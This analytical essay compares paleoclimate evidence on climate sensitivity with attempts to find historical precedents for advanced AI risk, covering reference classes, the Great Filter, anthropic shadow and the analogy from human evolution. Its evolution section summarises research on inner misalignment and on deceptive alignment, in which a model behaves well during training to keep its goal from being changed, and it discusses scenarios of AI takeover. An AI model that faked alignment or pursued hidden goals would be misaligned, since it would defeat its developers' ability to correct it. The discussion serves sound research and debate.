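Vezér's example is the claim that the northern hemisphere was warmer in recent decades than in any comparable period for at least 400 years. The best-known graph behind this claim, the "hockey stick" of 1999, drew fierce criticism. But borehole temperatures indicate about 1 °C of northern warming between 1500 and 2000, and glacier lengths indicate about 0.8 °C of global warming between 1600 and 2000. A US National Research Council report in 2006 found that several kinds of later evidence supported the graph's basic conclusion. Vezér adds that all the lines of evidence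 could have failed together if they had depended on one calibration method and that method had been badly wrong.

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, adopts Jonah Schupbach's view that agreement between results supports a hypothesis when the new result eliminates a rival explanation of the earlier ones. Parker applies this to the modern thermometer record. Critics had suggested that badly placed weather stations exaggerated the warming. One team then estimated land temperatures from air pressure and sea temperatures, without using any land thermometers, and found similar warming, which made the critics' explanation much less plausible.

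Parker's test works well for the LGM and the Pliocene, which give similar sensitivities after the pattern correction. If only the ice-age estimate existed, a mistake about dust could explain it. The Pliocene estimate doesn't depend on ice-age dust, so the rough agreement between the two counts against such a mistake. Similarly, an error in the Pliocene carbon dioxide estimate wouldn't affect the ice-age figure, which uses carbon dioxide measured in trapped air. But the agreement can't rule out a fault in the atmosphere models, because both corrections depend on them.

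Parker also argues that a result can be a measurement even if simulations helped to produce it, as in data assimilation. One condition is that sufficiently different methods agree within their stated errors. The two main LGM maps meet this condition, but the cooling in one is just inside the error range of the other.

### Combining the past with modern evidence

Sherwood and colleagues combined three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the thermometer record and the paleoclimate record. For each possible value of climate sensitivity, they calculated how well it fitted each line of evidence, then multiplied the results, as in the 25-to-1 example. This gave a median of 3.1 °C and a 66% range of 2.6–3.9 °C.

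Multiplying is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent, so they repeated the calculation with each line left out in turn. This covers the worst case, in which one line is badly wrong or only repeats another.

| Evidence used | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Without feedback physics | 3.1 °C | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
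| Without the thermometer record | 2.9 °C | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without the paleoclimate record | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.6 °C | 2.2–6.4 °C |

Leaving out the paleoclimate record raises the top of the 90% range from 4.7 to 6.4 °C but hardly changes the bottom.

The team also looked for errors that the lines of evidence might share. Modellers all know how much the world has warmed, and they might have favoured models that reproduce that warming. The estimates of individual feedbacks could then depend indirectly on the thermometer record. To guard against this, the team relied on satellite observations, detailed cloud simulations and other evidence that doesn't depend on a climate model's overall sensitivity.

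The most worrying shared error they found concerned the pattern effect. If carbon dioxide causes the uneven warming seen recently, estimates from both feedback physics and the thermometer record would be too high. Allowing for this widened the 90% range based on those two lines of evidence from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The change was small because each line's own errors were much larger than the shared one.

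Sherwood and colleagues left the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) out of the main calculation, partly because its proxies probably share errors with those for the Pliocene. In a test that assumed an 80% correlation between the errors, adding the PETM lowered the Pliocene estimate slightly. To allow for problems they might have missed, they gave a more cautious 66% range of 2.3–4.5 °C and a 90% range of 2.0–5.7 °C.

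Cooper and colleagues updated this calculation in 2026 with newer temperatures for the LGM and the Pliocene, and pattern corrections for both. The median fell to 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.4–3.4 °C and a 90% range of 2.1–4.0 °C. Under intermediate emissions, the new estimate implies 2.5 °C of warming by 2081–2100 (66% range 2.1–2.9 °C). Without the pattern corrections, the projected warming would be 2.7 °C (2.4–3.2 °C).

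This is a combined estimate, and its narrow range also depends on the thermometer record and feedback physics.

The two pattern corrections share atmosphere models and some reconstruction methods, so Cooper and colleagues tested how much this overlap matters. Matching pairs of estimates had a correlation of 0.56, but ignoring that correlation changed the results by less than 0.1 °C, presumably because errors in temperature and forcing matter more.

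That is reassuring, but the test measures only how the models differ from one another. If all five exaggerate the response of clouds to the pattern of warming, both corrections are too large, and the correlation wouldn't reveal it. The thermometer record offers some protection, because its own pattern correction raises the estimated sensitivity while the corrections for the past lower it. An exaggerated cloud response would therefore make the estimate from thermometers too high and the estimates from past climates too low, which is one of the buffered errors that Sherwood and colleagues describe.

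### A climate model that failed on the past

The paleoclimate record has shown that CESM2, a leading American climate model, was wrong, which it could not have done if it merely repeated what models already assume. CESM2 simulates the modern climate well but has a high climate sensitivity of 5.3 °C, compared with 4.2 °C for its predecessor, CESM1.2.

Jiang Zhu, a climate scientist at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and colleagues ran CESM2 with the geography, vegetation and carbon dioxide of the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago. According to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive*, the older model had reproduced the temperatures of that time remarkably well, but CESM2's simulated climate was too hot. Zhu concluded that CESM2's climate sensitivity was probably too high, and that it therefore probably forecast too much warming for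 a future with high carbon dioxide.

CESM2 also failed in a cold climate, making the LGM more than 11 °C colder than preindustrial times, while reconstructions range from about 4.5 to 7 °C colder. The reconstructions rely partly on simulations, but none comes close to 11 °C, so the choice of starting simulations can't explain the mismatch. *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) describes the model as overestimating the temperature change in both the Eocene and the LGM.

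Researchers swapped different versions of the cloud calculations into the model to find the fault. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* traces the excess cooling to new methods for simulating cloud droplets and ice crystal formation. One problem was an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Removing the cap and calculating cloud changes in shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cooling.

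The revised model, PaleoCalibr, has a sensitivity of about 4 °C and still reproduces the warming of the twentieth century. The effect of aerosols on its clouds is 20% weaker than in CESM2. This may explain why the modern record had not exposed the fault in CESM2, where a stronger response to greenhouse gases and stronger cooling from aerosols could partly offset each other over the past century. The errors did not cancel under ice-age conditions, where the forcing is much larger and has a different mix of causes.

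Researchers can use the paleoclimate record to rule out an extreme model more easily than to choose among moderate ones. Earlier models used to simulate the Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) had climate sensitivities of about 2 to 5 °C, and Sherwood and colleagues did not expect the ice-age evidence to distinguish clearly between them. Researchers also used the LGM to revise CESM2, so the improved match between the revised model, PaleoCalibr, and the ice age is not an independent test. A climate they didn't use for the revision would be a fairer test.

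## Whether anything like advanced AI has happened before

Researchers could use the ice age to find the fault in CESM2 because it happened, left traces, and followed the same physics as the modern climate. To check claims about advanced AI in the same way, they would need a similar record. The climate case suggests five conditions that such a record should meet.

| Condition | How the climate record meets it |
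|---|---|
| Earlier instances of the same kind of system | The air and oceans of the ice age obeyed the same physics as today's |
| Measurable traces of both cause and outcome | Bubbles in ice contain the old carbon dioxide, and shells record the temperature |
| A known mechanism linking past and present | Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way in any century |
| Differences that researchers can correct for | Models estimate the effects of ice sheets and of the pattern of warming |
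| A record not filtered by its outcomes | Mud and ice built up whether the planet warmed or cooled |

A record is filtered by outcome if some outcomes leave nobody to read it. Similarly, a historian who learns about a battle only from its survivors may underestimate how deadly it was.

The climate record meets these conditions imperfectly. For example, Pliocene carbon dioxide levels are disputed and the corrections for ice sheets depend on models, both of which widen the range of error. Having no earlier instance is a more serious problem, because then there is nothing to measure or correct.

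### Four claims about AI

Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous usually combine several claims, and each would need a different kind of record.

- Training yields unintended goals. Developers reward a system for certain behaviour, and it ends up pursuing something else. People who look for a precedent usually cite human evolution.
- More capable agents displace others. The usual precedents are extinctions and conquests.
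- Progress can accelerate sharply. Here people cite the history of economic growth.
- Control can be lost. A true precedent would be a system that its makers could no longer stop or correct because it had become more capable than they were.

Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the others. For example, progress could accelerate while AI systems remained obedient, and people could lose control of a system that had improved slowly. A forecast of human extinction usually depends on several of the claims being true, so it is the hardest to support from any record.

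### The argument that AI has no reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case for their outcomes to inform the forecast. For instance, an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class.

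Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between predicting car accidents and predicting AI risk "a matter of degree, not kind", because even an insurer has to decide which drivers are similar. They suggest that this decision might change an estimate of accident risk by 20%. Politics leaves more room for choice. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps determine whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

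With a good theory, scientists can estimate the risk of a kind of event that has never been observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and governance. Estimates of AI risk therefore depend on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

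Track records can't show whom to believe, either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

Other forecasters reply that imperfect reference classes are still worth using. Tetlock defends the method even for events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that putting probabilities on unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several classes and several ways of combining them. Estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and estimates of the chance that AI comes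 to control the resources people now hold ranged from 5% to 60%.

The highest of those extinction estimates is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the choice of reference class largely determines the answer. By comparison, changing the assumed ice-age cooling from 4.5 to 7 °C raised the estimate of climate sensitivity by a factor of about 1.6. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to confident low estimates, and a government that leaves AI unrestricted is relying on some view of the risk too. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle, not evidence about AI. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and that forecast has no reference class either. Imperfect classes seem reasonable as rough starting points, as long as nobody treats the results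 as measurements.

True earlier instances would be much better evidence. They could only have occurred on other planets or in Earth's distant past.

### Other civilisations

Astronomers have searched for signs of alien technology for more than 60 years and found none. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argued that this silence is a warning about our own future. Life on Earth has tended to spread into every place it could use. If travel between stars is possible, a few members of a civilisation could start settling the galaxy even if the rest chose to stay at home. Hanson thought small, self-reproducing machine intelligences could do this and would visibly alter the places they settled, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors.

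Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to this kind of expansion. They include the first self-copying molecule, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled animals, and tool users with big brains. The last two are humanity's present state and the expansion itself. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed all nine, so at least one must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If the improbable step is behind us, we have been lucky, but if it is ahead, our prospects are poor. Finding independently evolved life elsewhere would therefore probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

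Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is the obstacle. Rival groups might hand military decisions to AI and stumble into nuclear war, or a superintelligent system might later eliminate its makers. Because AI advances faster than space travel, Garrett expects the disaster to come before a civilisation can settle other planets, and puts the typical lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100–200 years. To work out how many should exist now, he uses the Drake equation:

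N = R × f(planets) × n × f(life) × f(intelligence) × f(technology) × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that are sending out radio signals, and L is how many years each one does so. R is the number of stars formed per year, and n is the number of habitable planets per planetary system. The other terms are the fractions of stars with planets, of habitable planets that develop life, of those that develop intelligence, and of those that develop technology. Garrett puts the product of the three astronomical terms (R, f(planets) and n) at about 0.1. If the product of the three biological and technological fractions is also 0.1, which is optimistic, N is 0.01 × L. For an L of 100 to 200 years, that gives one or two civilisations, few enough that astronomers could easily have missed them.

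This shows that the proposal is compatible with the silence, but anything else that ended civilisations within 200 years would give the same N. The calculation also depends on the optimistic 0.1. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If the true figure were one in ten billion, N would be only 0.1 even if civilisations lasted for ten billion years, which would explain the silence without a disaster.

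Explaining the silence by AI in particular raises another problem. An AI that destroyed its makers and survived could still spread through the galaxy, where astronomers might see its work. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel, so the explanation works only if the machines perish too. That might happen in an early nuclear war, but it is harder to see why a superintelligence capable of exterminating its makers would always die soon afterwards.

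One answer is that a rational AI would not want to expand, because the desire to conquer space comes from human concerns with prestige. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that view of human motives but argues that rationality depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce its own risk of destruction would have reason to send out at least a few quiet probes. We might not notice such probes, which weakens the objection to Garrett a little. But an explanation based on them works only if every AI in the galaxy is discreet.

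Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, question whether the lack of evidence for alien civilisations needs explaining. They attribute the puzzle to using a single best guess for each term in the Drake equation. In one of their examples, nine factors determine the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it is empty would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make civilisations very rare.

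They then repeated the exercise with distributions meant to reflect what scientists know. The greatest uncertainty was how often life begins, which they allowed to vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The average for N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The probability that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raised these to 53–99.6% and 39–85%, depending on how strong the evidence of absence is taken to be.

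For Garrett's proposal, the more important result is that the silence lowered the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of two at most. For now, then, the silence mostly suggests that life is rare, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. This conclusion depends on their very wide range for the origin of life, and it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty in the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

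We have found no trace of any other civilisation. Even if many have existed and died out, the lack of traces is a poor record of AI, because nobody can check whether they built AI, what goals it had or how they lost control of it.

### An earlier civilisation on Earth

In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether geologists would notice evidence in Earth's rocks if an industrial civilisation had existed many millions of years before humans. They doubt that there was one, but found it hard to rule out.

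Few objects from an ancient civilisation would survive. The oldest large area of exposed land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Ocean crust sinks back into the Earth's interior, so no seafloor sediment is older than about 170 million years. Cities cover less than 1% of the land today, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of any ancient surface. Fossils are little help. Only a few thousand nearly complete specimens remain of all the dinosaurs that ever lived, and a species that existed as briefly as ours has might have left none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that people would be unlikely to find objects or skeletons from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

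Chemical traces spread more widely. In most deep-sea mud, our industrial era will be a layer a few centimetres thick. Its carbon isotopes will reflect the burning of fossil fuels, its oxygen isotopes will reflect a sudden warming, and its nitrogen isotopes will reflect the use of fertiliser. Shells will have dissolved in more acidic water, and metals such as lead and chromium will be more plentiful. Many species will disappear, and the remains of rats and cats will turn up almost everywhere.

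Much of this is also true of the PETM. Schmidt and Frank report that almost all the changes found so far for that event are in the same direction as those expected from human activity and of comparable size. The PETM also had spikes in metals.

Any large release of carbon from living things would have much the same effects, and the North Atlantic magma is enough to explain such a release, so the resemblance isn't evidence of a civilisation. The only clear traces of industry would be plastics, some synthetic chemicals and, after a nuclear war, plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 81 million years. Their absence would prove little, since another species might never have made them. Schmidt and Frank warn against proposing a civilisation without positive evidence, because an imaginary one can be made to fit almost any observation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of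 possible signs of technology, finds that the evidence overwhelmingly favours natural causes.

Zeebe and colleagues estimated that the onset took at least 4,000 years, which also counts against an industrial cause, since people have released their industrial carbon in under 300. Schmidt and Frank are right that dating alone can't settle the question, because the mud can blur or miss an event lasting only a few centuries.

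If a future sediment core contained ancient plastic, the plastic would show that somebody had built factories, but the core would contain no trace of their software. A civilisation that lost control of its AI could therefore leave the same few centimetres of sediment as one that never invented the computer.

### Outcomes that leave no observers

If AI had ever wiped out every observer on Earth, nobody would be here to find the evidence. Philosophers call this kind of problem an observation selection effect, which means that the conditions needed for someone to observe anything limit what they can observe.

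In an example from Hanson, you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when you open all five in time, the last three take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. You couldn't tell from those times that the last lock was a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, we can't tell how improbable complex cells were from how long they took to evolve on Earth.

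Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this idea to natural disasters. Ćirković had proposed an earlier version in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

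PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record understates the danger by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so they would place no confidence in historical estimates of events that nobody could survive. The remedy is evidence from elsewhere, such as craters on the Moon or exploding stars in other galaxies.

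The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this overlooks our survival, which is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. If they were frequent and usually fatal, we would probably not be here. The table uses a hypothetical history of 11 periods in which people survived and one eruption occurred, with Q still 0.1. It compares a true eruption chance of 1 in 2 per period with a chance of 1 in 11, which matches the record.

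| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if it is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower chance, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 9.9% | The higher chance, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower chance, by about 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues were right that survivors could find a quiet record even on a dangerous planet. But survival is much stronger evidence for the safer planet, and Q cancels out of the full calculation, so the best estimate is the observed frequency, 1 in 11. Thomas adds that a Martian who had watched the Earth from a safe distance would reach the same answer from the same facts, so it shouldn't matter that a human could never have observed a fatal eruption. An online critique, *against anthropic shadow*, reaches a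 similar conclusion.

Thomas acknowledges that one step is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how to reason when chance determines how many observers exist. But the criticism seems right for Ćirković and colleagues' example. A short record can still miss a rare disaster through ordinary sampling error.

Neither side's argument provides a record for AI. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, estimated natural risks from the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. Our survival is good evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, which were a threat throughout. It is almost no evidence about the danger of AI, which did not exist for almost all of that time. Ćirković and colleagues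 themselves say that deep history is generally of little use for estimating hazards that people create.

A possible exception is an AI that came from elsewhere in space. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) list a hostile race of space-colonising robots among possible catastrophes. They estimated an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters from the fact that Earth formed relatively late. If such disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers should be on planets that formed early. For one kind of disaster, a collapse of the vacuum of space, Ćirković and colleagues report a limit of less than one in a billion per year. These limits apply to destruction arriving from outside, so they don't show how often civilisations lose control of AI they have built themselves.

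### Was Earth's climate lucky?

The same problem affects the oldest part of the climate record. Earth has stayed habitable for three or four billion years while the Sun brightened by about 30%. In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell simulated thousands of planets with randomly generated climate feedbacks, each for three billion years. According to Eos, a planet that stayed habitable in one run had only a 39% chance of doing so in the next. Tyrrell concluded that luck and stabilising feedbacks both contributed.

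If most rocky planets share a natural thermostat, such as the weathering of rock, the simulation's random feedbacks are unrealistic and it exaggerates the role of chance. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025) discusses the idea that life regulates the climate, and the alternative that stable conditions are just a by-product of what organisms do.

Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that, because of observer selection, Earth may be overdue for a catastrophe such as runaway warming, and a small human action could trigger it. Thomas's argument counts against this, because a planet so easily destabilized would probably not have lasted this long. During the PETM, Earth was about 20 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, and it recovered. That recovery doesn't guarantee safety now, since the Sun was slightly dimmer then and the record can't rule out a threshold in conditions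 Earth has never experienced.

This problem affects estimates of climate sensitivity much less, because they depend on how far the planet warmed or cooled under a given forcing, not on how many times it avoided disaster. If life tends to die out on planets with very high sensitivity, observers will mostly live on planets with lower sensitivity, but that doesn't make their measurements of their own planet wrong.

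## Human evolution as an earlier case of optimisation producing a mind

Natural selection produced one species with general intelligence on Earth, though no other civilisation has left anything to examine. People who worry about advanced AI cite human evolution as a precedent for both unintended goals and a sudden growth in ability.

### From natural selection to unintended goals

The argument about goals has five steps:

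1. Natural selection favoured whatever traits led to more surviving offspring.
2. It produced minds that want other things, such as sex, sweet food, comfort and status.
3. Once people had the means, they pursued those things in ways that reduced their reproduction.
4. Developers train AI in a similar way, by repeatedly making the changes that improve a score.
5. A trained AI may therefore also acquire goals that differ from what the score measures, and act on them once it has the means.

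The usual example is contraception. For most of human history, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they wanted them. Reliable contraception let people have sex without having children. In more than half of all countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population steady. Few men try to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, though it would spread their genes very effectively.

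Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the AI version of this problem its vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper concerns trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for actions that serve some goal. It calls this mesa-optimisation. Training optimises the model, the model optimises something else in turn, and the two goals may differ. Inner misalignment is that difference: the system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. (If the reward was a poor measure of what the developers wanted in the first place, the problem is outer misalignment.)

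Suppose a developer trains a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program that seeks the coin and one that just heads right will earn the same score. The developer can't tell which one training has produced until the coin is somewhere else.

Hubinger and colleagues spent much of the paper on which tasks and training methods make a trained model likely to be an optimiser, and they did not claim that every model is one. They also described deceptive alignment, in which a model whose goal differs from the intended one behaves well during training so that training does not change its goal. Human evolution has no precedent for this, since our ancestors did not pretend to want children in order to stop selection from changing what they wanted.

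In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in areas far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects their abilities, but not their alignment, to carry over to those areas. One reason people give is that plans based on false beliefs fail, which corrects the beliefs, but no similar failure corrects a goal that differs from the developers'.

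*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought the argument to a general readership and put more weight on unpredictability. Selection for energy-rich food gave people a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Somebody who knew only what selection had favoured would have struggled to predict that. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are equally unable to predict what a very powerful AI would want, and that almost any such AI would kill everyone. The evolutionary case is relevant to the first claim but much less to the second, which depends on further claims about how powerful the AI would be and what it would do.

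In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments. His approach to safety is to control AI systems' motivations and options well enough that people can use the systems' labour. This is a lower standard than giving an AI exactly the values its developers intended. An AI could have some odd goals and still meet it, provided those goals didn't lead to serious harm in the situations the AI actually encountered.

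### Whether training resembles natural selection

Quintin Pope makes the most detailed criticism of the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope mainly argues that evolution shaped a learning process over a great many lifetimes, while AI training shapes the finished mind directly.

Evolution had to work that way because the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which can hold about 6 billion bits of information. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection, a genome that specified them all would have to be about 16,000 times larger. Selection could therefore influence the brain's layout, its rules for learning and what people find pleasant or painful, but each person has to learn the rest. AI training adjusts the connections themselves.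 Evolution also doesn't correct someone who is learning the "wrong" behaviour during their lifetime, whereas a developer can notice a fault and retrain the model.

Pope also disputes the usual treatment of people as a system that evolution trained in an ancestral environment and then released into a modern one. People learn throughout their lives, so Pope regards someone who grows up in a modern city as a new training run on new data. Two training runs on different data will produce different behaviour, but that difference is weak evidence about whether one finished model will change its behaviour when its surroundings change.

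This argument is convincing for tastes that people learn, but less so for inborn ones. Newborns like sweetness before they have had much chance to learn anything, and that liking stayed the same when food became plentiful. So an inborn taste did suit one environment and misfire in another. In Pope's terms, however, that taste corresponds to the reward used in training, not to the trained model. The closest AI equivalent would be a reward that stops tracking what the developers want, which is nearer to outer misalignment than to the inner misalignment that the example is usually used to illustrate.

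Pope argues that developers would repeat evolution's failure only if they built an inner learner whose rewards did not include human goals, gave it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. No sane developer would do this. Since Pope wrote, however, AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why*. Such training resembles natural selection a little more closely, because it rewards a result without specifying how to reach it. But developers still choose the rewards and can inspect the behaviour, and nothing suggests an imbalance of a billion to one.

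Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), offers an improved version of the analogy, which gives reasons for both reassurance and concern. It also presents the view, opposite to Soares's, that alignment carries over further than ability does. Byrnes reconciles the two views partly by pointing out that they assume different amounts of supervision, and ends up mostly pessimistic. An AI that learns on its own for long periods would be more like the human case than one whose developers check its work as it learns. If so, the relevance of evolution depends on how companies choose to train their systems, which we can't learn from the human past.

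Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI, not even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would also rule out most other reference-class arguments. Paleoclimate researchers apply a milder version of Pope's standard. When they found that Pliocene ice sheets had changed the pattern of warming, they corrected for the difference and kept using the Pliocene as evidence. Pope is right that a case with a different mechanism can't supply a probability, but it can still refute a general claim. Humans are a counterexample to the claim that strong selection for one result must produce a mind that wants that result.

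### Whether evolution failed at all

Kaj Sotala raised a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Selection favours particular traits in particular places, such as thick fur where winters are cold. Fitness measures how strongly it favours them and is not itself a target. People still have sexual desire, attachment to their children and a taste for calories, so on this view evolution produced roughly what it selected for and had no further goal.

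*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four major definitions of fitness and argues that, under each of them, fitness can measure the intensity of selection. This explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

But much the same is true of AI training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well and need not produce any desire for high scores. Sotala's point is a reason to doubt that evolution "failed", but the practical worry remains that training in one setting produces habits and preferences that may have unwelcome effects in another. Unlike evolution, developers have intentions that those effects could frustrate.

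Other critics say humans are an evolutionary success. There are more than 8 billion of us and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Birth rates have been falling widely for about two centuries, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

The world's 8 billion people may not be evidence that human goals match what selection favours. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a forum post, argues that selection in sexual species acts on a gene's share of the species' descendants, not on their total number. If every family doubled in size, the population would grow but no gene's share would change.

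If the original argument is right, we should also expect high birth rates before contraception, because behaviour would diverge only once people had the means. That leaves very little evidence, because only a few generations have had reliable contraception. Women worldwide still have slightly more than two children on average, and many people want children for their own sake. Selection also continues, and presumably now favours people who want large families. The mismatch in humans is therefore partial and its outcome still uncertain, so the human case is weaker than people who make the argument usually assume.

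### Small changes in the brain and a large jump in power

Comparing humans with chimpanzees supports the other claim, that ability can grow suddenly. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing similar. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest improvement in an AI might too.

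The evidence comes from skulls and dated sites. The volumes below are approximate.

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 400 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 million years ago | 600 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 110,000 years ago | 600–1,200 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,400–1,500 |
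| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | 1,350 |

Brain volume tripled over about 3 million years and had reached its modern level by around 300,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and industry about 250 years ago. The jump in human power was therefore extremely fast by evolutionary standards, but most of it came long after brains had stopped growing. Larger brains may have been necessary for that jump, but they clearly weren't enough to cause it on their own.

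Brain size is also a crude guide to ability. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from an Indonesian island, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's and seems to have made stone tools. A skull preserves the volume and rough shape of a brain but not its wiring, so an important change in wiring could have left no trace in the fossils.

The timing is uncertain as well. The oldest known example of anything gives only a minimum age, and wood, songs and speech rarely leave traces. Archaeologists have found pigments and shell beads in Africa that are more than 100,000 years old. These finds suggest that art and ornaments appeared more gradually than archaeologists once thought, when they placed a burst of both about 50,000 years ago.

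Pope attributes the jump to culture and roughly estimates how large the effect could be. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If humans passed on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. Pope treats a brain update as equal to a whole generation of selection, and the one part in 10,000 is a guess, so the result only indicates the rough scale of the effect.

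On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when knowledge started to build up across generations. AI developers have no comparable gain left to make, because their models already learn from what earlier generations wrote down.

Other animals also have culture. Young chimpanzees learn from older ones how to crack nuts with stones, and many birds learn their songs. Humans seem special in how much each generation adds to what it inherits. We can't tell from fossils whether that ability depended on a small change in the brain, perhaps one that made language possible, but if it did, a small change caused a large jump through culture.

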